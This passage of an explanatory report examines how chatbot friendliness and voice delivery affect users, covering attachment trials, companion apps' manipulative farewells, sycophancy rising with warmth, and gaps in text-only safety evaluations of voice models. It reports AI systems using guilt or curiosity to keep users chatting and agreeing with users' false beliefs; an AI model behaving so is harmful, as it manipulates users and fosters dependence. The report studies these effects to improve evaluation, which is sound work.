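Here $h$ is the activity in one layer of the model, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. Participants used chatbots with a dose of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Negative doses made the chatbot colder and more formal, and positive doses made it friendlier. Users could not easily undo this. When simulated users asked a chatbot to change its manner partway through a conversation, steered models hardly changed, while models whose manner was set by written instructions changed a great deal.

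The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two friendlier versions with the two colder ones. Every outcome is scored from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference with the friendlier versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
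| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Wanting to consult it and acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The friendlier versions also left people in a slightly better mood after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month and didn't carry over into mental health. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The friendlier versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow ranges make it unlikely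 that friendliness does much to help or harm the average person's emotional or social health within a month.

Ratings for engagement and attachment were highest at the moderate relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and lower at the full dose. Similarly, Rahman and Desai's moderately enthusiastic assistant was more likeable than their most enthusiastic one. The researchers who tested these doses also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as a dose of 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already approaching the most appealing level.

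This is strong evidence about a friendly character but weaker evidence about tone, because the steering vector also added content by making the chatbot claim experiences and reveal things about itself. Steering also raised sycophancy, from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at a dose of 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than participants experienced. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar link when they trained models to be warmer. Some of the participants' attachment may therefore have come from the chatbot agreeing with them.

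### Wanting the chatbot more while liking it less

In the first session, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the friendlier versions less engaging over time and the colder ones more engaging. Companies often train chatbots on people's reactions to a single conversation, so they may overestimate how much users will enjoy a friendly manner after a month.

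Sadness at the end of the week's conversations also rose over the same period, and faster with the friendlier versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling driven to have more). For example, a smoker may badly want a cigarette but barely enjoy it.

To see how many individuals followed this pattern, the researchers estimated whether each person's liking and sadness rose or fell over the month. For 23% of participants, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependence. They express the effect of friendliness on this risk as the number needed to harm:

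$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{\text{risk with friendlier versions} - \text{risk with colder versions}}$$

One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a friendlier version, or about 4 in 100. There was one extra person for every 11, or about 9 in 100, among those who had a friendlier version and also discussed personal matters, compared with those who had a colder version and discussed policy.

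"Harm" is a strong word for this. The method uses only the direction of each person's trend lines, not their steepness, so someone who becomes very slightly sadder and less engaged counts as showing signs of dependence. Each person also rated their sadness only four times, and most of the average rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Being sad that something pleasant is ending is different from being unable to stop using it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that growing attachment is normal in good relationships too, but they find it more worrying here because people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed.

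The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in people's behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about half as high in a separate group who had talked to a chatbot only once. Overall, the friendlier versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones, because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye. Some of them may have wanted to see whether it would become friendlier. Nearly 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

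### Chatbots that discourage people from leaving

Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving mainly through what they say, rather than how they say it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Across 1,200 of these farewells, the most-downloaded companion apps used a manipulative tactic 37% of the time. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie the chatbot had taken that day.

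The researchers then tried such replies on 3,300 US adults in controlled chats. The most effective replies made people up to 14 times as active after they said goodbye. People normally do very little at that point, so even an increase that large may amount to only a few messages. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment did not explain the effect.

These tactics depend mostly on what the chatbot says, so changing only its tone would leave them largely intact. "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you" offers information, and it would probably arouse curiosity even in a flat voice. "I exist solely for you" makes a claim about what the chatbot is and what leaving would do to it. That claim makes the user feel guilty, though a trembling voice might add to the guilt.

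The tactics also work differently from the attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where participants grew sadder about losing a chatbot they had got to know over weeks. De Freitas and colleagues could keep people in a conversation within minutes by annoying them. Manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A tactic can therefore lengthen a conversation while making long-term use less likely. A company that counts only minutes of use would notice the longer conversations some time before it noticed any loss of users.

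### Comfort or dependence?

An expressive chatbot might be good for lonely people because it is available late at night and makes them feel understood. Their sadness when they lose access to it may be harmless. The opposing view is that the chatbot's friendly manner makes it hard to give up, and that people spend evenings with it when they could be making friends.

Many of the usual measurements cannot show whether a chatbot comforts people or makes them dependent, because either would produce similar results. A person who gets comfort from a chatbot will be sad to lose it and will want another, and so will a person who has become dependent on it. Time spent is just as ambiguous. The two views differ more in what they predict for the rest of a person's life. If the chatbot comforts people, they should become less lonely than similar people without one and see their friends as often as before.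 If it creates dependence, they should find it hard to cut down, see less of other people, and feel worse after losing it than if they had never had it.

The month-long results fit neither the view that friendly chatbots comfort users nor the view that they make users dependent very well. The friendlier versions increased attachment without improving mental health, which is evidence against the first view, at least for ordinary adults chatting for 10 minutes a day. But they did not worsen mental health or social contact either, and dependence should eventually worsen at least one of them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the downside may be that the chats took time people could have spent on better things.

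Their comparison of topics gives that idea some support. People who spent the month discussing personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had used a chatbot only once, while those who discussed policy were a little better off. Talking to a chatbot about one's problems may therefore be less beneficial than discussing policy, rather than harmful. The comparison with one-time users is less reliable, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. It also fits poorly with the paper's broader claim that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit.

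A more decisive trial would compare a group with no chatbot to groups that hear the same words in either a plain or an expressive voice. Researchers would randomly assign daily time limits for using the chatbot, so that heavy users were not self-selected. They would then take the chatbot away and follow everyone for several months. Kirk and colleagues measured mental health in the final session, before participants had spent any time without the chatbot, so they could not tell how long the sadness lasted.

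### Who seems most affected?

In the first version of the MIT and OpenAI paper, Fang and colleagues found in exploratory analyses that people who tended to become emotionally attached to others were lonelier at the end of the study, and that people who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. Trust may be as much a result of dependence as a cause of it.

The topic of conversation seems to matter too. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, discussing personal matters raised reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points out of 100, about three times as much as a friendlier manner did. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations mostly made no difference to attachment. Friendlier chatbots seemed to remember more even when they had no memory, so a friendly manner may give users much of the feeling of being known.

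People probably also differ in how readily they treat a chatbot as a person. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) followed 183 people to examine whether seeing a companion chatbot as humanlike helps explain its effects on their social lives. If it does, an expressive voice could have the most effect on people who already tend to see chatbots as humanlike.

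This evidence largely leaves out the users people worry about most. Kirk and colleagues recruited adults from the general population, but the lawsuits they mention over chatbots and suicide involve young users. About a third of their participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and only 4% did so daily. Serious harm to a group that small can barely change the average. If a friendly chatbot lowered the emotional health of 5% of users by half a standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by 0.025 standard deviations, well within the range the trial could not rule out.

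## Can a safety evaluation that reads only the text miss these effects?

A safety evaluation that reads only the text would give the gentle and brisk versions of the refund notice the same score, because their transcripts are identical. It would miss any harm caused by the voice or the timing. How much harm that might be is uncertain, and some known failures happened because nobody had checked for a problem that was visible in the text.

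### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice

A *content-only evaluation* scores the text or transcript of a reply without measuring its delivery or its effect on people. OpenAI relied heavily on this method when it tested GPT-4o's voice in 2024. The company already had large sets of written test prompts, so it used a speech system to read them aloud. GPT-4o answered in speech, and a classifier scored a transcript of the answer. OpenAI judged the audio directly only where it had to, as in its tests for voice cloning.

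OpenAI reused written prompts so that it could compare speech with text. GPT-4o scored 0.95 out of 1 for avoiding unsafe content in text and 0.93 in speech, according to the PDF version of the system card. The web version lists 0.99 for text and 1.0 for speech. Both pairs suggest that GPT-4o's training to refuse harmful requests carried over to speech, but they can't show whether a reply with acceptable words is also acceptable in every tone of voice.

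Most of the safeguards in the finished product also relied on text. A moderation model checked transcripts of what users and GPT-4o said. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent content more strictly in speech than in writing because it thought speech might be "more evocative or harmful". But it enforced this restriction by checking a transcript of the user's request for erotic or violent language. This could block a request for violent speech, but it would not prevent GPT-4o from reading an ordinary sentence in a menacing voice.

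The exception was voice cloning. GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice by accident, which would not show up in a transcript. OpenAI therefore built a classifier that compared the model's voice with an approved one as it spoke, and stopped the output if they didn't match. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and only about 4% of its alarms in English were false. Automated checks of sound can therefore work when there is a recording of the right voice to compare with. A manipulative tone is harder to detect because there is no such reference for it.

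OpenAI's large automated tests of GPT-4o mostly relied on transcripts alone, but people also listened to the model. OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers to look for problems, and in the last phase 65 of them talked to the model through a phone app. The company's test of voice persuasion also measured people's opinions.

### What developers report now

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a newer voice model that can listen and speak at the same time, and introduces what the company calls voice-native evaluations. For one set, OpenAI transcribed recordings that users had agreed to share, generated the model's replies and scored them for safety. For another, it wrote difficult prompts and converted them to speech. These prompts should be more realistic than the old written tests, but OpenAI does not describe scoring how the replies sounded. If the model answered the transcripts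 in the first set rather than the recordings, the test also left out the user's tone, such as whether someone was crying while saying "I'm fine."

On tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to the chatbot, GPT-Live-1 scored higher than its predecessor on synthetic prompts (0.91 compared with 0.72) but lower on prompts from real users (0.82 compared with 0.88). The drop was not statistically significant, but one might have expected an improvement, because OpenAI built the test around cases that the older model had handled badly. The company notes that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, which may be why the gains on synthetic prompts did not carry over.

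OpenAI had people judge GPT-Live's delivery for quality rather than safety. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that people strongly preferred GPT-Live to the older voice model in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, which tested its turn-taking, interruptions and naturalness. OpenAI could ask the same people whether they felt pressured or attached. It also plans to monitor emotional reliance over a longer period now that the model is in use.

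*Amazon Nova Sonic* (2025) describes the most direct checks on delivery. Amazon reports checking that the model's prosody and tone "remain appropriate" and having testers try to provoke manipulative or harmful tones. It does not define an appropriate tone or publish results from these checks, but it does publish results on quality. Listeners preferred Nova Sonic's feminine American voice to GPT-4o in 57% of comparisons and preferred GPT-4o in 36%.

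Google publishes less about voice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) lists safety policies on subjects such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions, and describes automated and human testing in general terms. Neither it nor Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) gives separate safety scores for speech. Companies may run tests that they don't publish, so these documents may not show everything the developers did.

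### What a text-only score can miss

A text-only score can miss a problem that is not in the text, that the scorer doesn't check for, or that develops in the user. The shop's refund chatbot could have each of these kinds of problem.

| Why the score misses the problem | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript leaves out the delivery | A soothing voice makes customers less likely to appeal | Let people hear the same words in different voices |
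| The scoring rubric ignores the wording | "You don't want the hassle of an appeal" passes a check of the facts | Add a question about pressure to the rubric |
| The effect develops in people over time | A lonely customer starts chatting to the bot every night and stops seeing friends | Follow users for weeks |

The best evidence that delivery matters comes from experiments that kept the words the same. On compar:IA, identical answers won far fewer votes when they appeared all at once, and listeners in Van Zant and Berger's study were slightly more persuaded by a confident reading. These experiments measured judgments and choices about fairly harmless subjects. They show that a transcript can leave out something that influences people, but not that a chatbot's delivery has caused serious harm.

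There is stronger evidence of harmful wording that evaluators failed to look for. OpenAI introduced its test for emotional reliance in October 2025, after releasing GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version scored 0.507 when tested retrospectively, while the updated version scored 0.976. The August version scored 0.874 on an existing test about suicidal intent. The low score on emotional reliance means that the problem was already in the text when OpenAI released the model. It does not mean that half of GPT-5's ordinary replies encouraged dependence, because OpenAI chose difficult cases that its models were getting wrong.

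The warm models trained by Ibrahim and colleagues refused harmful requests about as often as the original models, so they would have passed a test of refusals even though they agreed with more false beliefs. Adding a test of factual accuracy when users are sad or mistaken would catch this from the text alone.

Some developers already score style. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card has a separate score for the tone of refusals, and its *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* card also reports tone alongside safety. A rude refusal would affect the refusal score, but a flattering answer might not, because the score covers only refusals.

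Effects that take weeks to appear are the hardest to find by reading. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, users of friendlier chatbots became increasingly sad about their conversations ending, even as they found the chatbots less engaging. An evaluator reading one friendly reply could not have predicted this. Reading a month of transcripts would help, but users may not tell a chatbot that they miss it or have stopped calling their friends. OpenAI's emotional-reliance score has the same limit, since it measures whether replies break the company's policy, not whether users become dependent.

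### Is reading the text good enough?

If a company can run only one kind of test, it should probably evaluate the text. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whatever the tone. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims largely explained how persuasive an AI was, and the companion apps that kept people from leaving did so mostly through the content of their messages. Busby and colleagues found that the gender of an AI caller's voice made no meaningful difference. Transcript tests can also cover thousands of topics overnight, while an experiment with people may take weeks to cover one.

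Tests of delivery also produce false alarms. A company that compares 20 harmless voices with its usual one, using the conventional 5% significance threshold, should expect about one to appear to differ by chance. Dropping that voice would not improve safety and may remove an option that some users find easier to understand.

These are good reasons to test the text first, and they are nearly decisive for dangerous instructions. They are less convincing for persuasion, because none of these studies compared the same claims in different voices, such as a confident one and an urgent one. Researchers could measure what share of the risk is detectable from a transcript, but they would have to score the same replies from both transcripts and listeners' reactions, then count the problems that appeared only in the reactions.

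The argument is weakest for attachment, because a friendly manner can make people attached to a chatbot without persuading them of anything. Someone reading the transcript could notice the chatbot presenting itself as a friend, but would have to study the users to find out how attached they have become.

Testing delivery need not be prohibitively expensive. ChatGPT has nine voices, so OpenAI could test each one on a few high-risk subjects instead of testing every possible reply. These tests would miss some effects, because a modern voice model also changes its tone as it speaks. Even small effects are worth some expense to detect in a product this popular. OpenAI reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. If a million people each made one decision and a voice changed 1% of those decisions, it would change 10,000.

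### Can another model listen instead?

A model that hears audio could in principle score tone as cheaply as a text model scores words. But it might guess the tone from the words. If it reports a sympathetic voice whenever the chatbot says "I'm so sorry", regardless of how that sounds, the evaluation is still measuring only content.

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tested for this by keeping a user's words the same and changing the emotion in the voice. A judge might hear a sentence spoken angrily and have to choose between a reply suited to anger and one suited to sadness. In an easier version, the judge heard both recordings and matched them to the two replies. The researchers also tried telling the judges to pay attention to emotion and prosody. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score 50%.

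| Judge | One recording | One recording, with the hint | Both recordings | Both recordings, with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2 | 65.3 | 84.3 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 60.1 | 80.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni-7B | 50.0 | 47.1 | 51.7 | 54.1 |

Gemini could detect the difference in emotion when it had both recordings, but it made little use of tone when it had only one. Evaluators rarely have a second recording with the same words and a different emotion, so they normally have to judge one recording alone.

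The judges did even worse on conversations of about ten turns in which the user became frustrated at different points. With one recording, all 11 judges scored between 47% and 55%, even with a hint. Five human volunteers did much better, scoring 88% to 92% on a sample of these conversations. Another five scored anywhere from 62% to 100% on the single sentences, so some of those sentences may be ambiguous even to people. Samples this small give only a rough standard for comparison.

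In two separate tests, the researchers also asked each judge to name the user's emotion and to choose a reply after being told the emotion in writing. Judges sometimes passed both tests but still chose the wrong reply from the audio. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that recognises anger will take it into account when scoring a conversation.

This experiment tested whether judges understood the user's tone. A safety evaluation also has to judge the chatbot's tone, which may be harder or easier. Google has released newer models since Gemini 3 Pro, so current judges may do better. *ParaS2S* (2025) reports the same weakness in earlier tests, where audio models tended to infer vocal qualities from the words. To fix this, it trained specialised models on the same sentences spoken in many styles. Those models label the emotion and tone, and a text model then reads the labels and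 the transcript. *ParaS2S* still treats human ratings as the gold standard and uses the automatic judge because human raters cost more.

Other benchmarks cover different parts of the problem. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tests whether a model's behaviour is safe, fair and respectful of privacy when the right answer to the same words depends on the speaker, the tone or the surroundings. For example, a question about alcohol may deserve a different answer if the speaker sounds like a child. It does not test how the model itself sounds. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) examines the model's own speech. A judge compares clips from two models and scores each from 0 to 3 on several vocal qualities. The scores measure how well a model controls those qualities, so a model could score well while using a manipulative voice.

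### Correcting rankings for style

Public rankings based on people's votes also mix content with style and delivery. A common way to separate them is to estimate how much voters reward each measurable feature and subtract it. In simplified form:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = (\theta_A-\theta_B)+\gamma\,(z_A-z_B)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's strength, $z$ is a feature of its answer, such as length, and $\gamma$ is how much voters favour that feature. The site estimates $\theta$ and $\gamma$ from many votes, then ranks the models by $\theta$ alone.

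On compar:IA, an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival gained roughly 14 percentage points in one of the analyses by Chen and colleagues. They suggest that ranking sites record how each answer appeared on the screen and adjust for that as well, or display every answer the same way. Suppose two models are equally good, but the site instantly replays stored answers for 40% of the first model's replies and none of the second's. With the penalty of 25.8 points for an instant replay, the first model would win only about 40% of the votes, and adjusting for replays would restore the tie.

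Using the same display is better where possible, because a statistical adjustment can remove too much. Longer answers often contain more useful facts, so a model may lose credit for its content when the site adjusts for length. The adjustment also covers only features that somebody has measured, and warmth is harder to measure than length.

### Designing a matched-delivery test

The most direct way to measure the effect of delivery is to give people the same words in different voices. Suppose a shop wants to replace its chatbot's plain voice with a gentle one, and its safety team worries that customers with a good case will give up instead of appealing.

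The team could write ten refusal notices for different products, each stating the deadline and the right to appeal. Using ten makes the result less likely to depend on one odd recording. A speech system would read each notice in both voices, and the team would check that the words and stressed syllables matched. Each participant would hear one notice in one voice. Before and after hearing it, participants would rate how fair the 30-day limit is on a scale from 0 to 100. They would also report their valence and arousal and choose whether to appeal.

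A third group should hear the plain voice give one extra reason for the limit. The team could then tell whether the gentle voice changed opinions more or less than the extra reason did.

The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1-r^2)}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and $r$ is the correlation between people's ratings before and after the notice. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $d$. Van Zant and Berger's smallest effect was 0.15, so the team might set $d$ to that. With a correlation of 0.7, it would need 356 people per group. Without the initial rating, it would need 697 per group. If 15% of participants drop out, the team should recruit 419 per group, or 1,257 in all.

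If the test then showed no difference with the gentle voice, the margin of error would be about 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. The team could reasonably rule out an effect of 0.15, which they couldn't do with the same result from a smaller test.

Whether customers appeal matters more to them than how they rate fairness, but measuring that choice takes a larger sample. To detect a change of five percentage points, such as the rise from 76% to 81% in Van Zant and Berger's experiment, the team would need about 1,050 people per group. It might compare several voices using fairness ratings, which need fewer people, and then test whether the most worrying voice changes how many customers appeal.

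A test of whether an emotional voice makes a medical falsehood more believable could leave participants believing the falsehood, so the researchers should correct it afterwards. After its voice persuasion test, OpenAI played participants clips that supported the opposing view. A test of one message can't show how a voice affects people over a month.

### What the law could reach

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort behaviour substantially, or has that effect, by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Because the ban covers techniques and not just statements,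 it could apply to a voice or to the timing of a message. The Act's preamble mentions sounds that people cannot consciously perceive, but a chatbot's tone is usually audible, so a case about tone would more likely depend on whether it was manipulative.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft addressed style more directly, though the regulator could change the wording before the rules took effect. The draft covered services that imitate human personality and ways of communicating and interact emotionally with users through text, images, sound or video. It would have barred providers from using "emotional traps" to push users into unreasonable decisions, and from designing services to control users psychologically or make them dependent. Providers would also have had to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were.

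A transcript would be incomplete evidence under either set of rules, because both deal with what happens to users. The European ban would probably not cover a gentle voice that cost a few customers their refunds, because the harm would be too small, but it might cover a voice that steered people into ruinous loans, even if everything it said was accurate.
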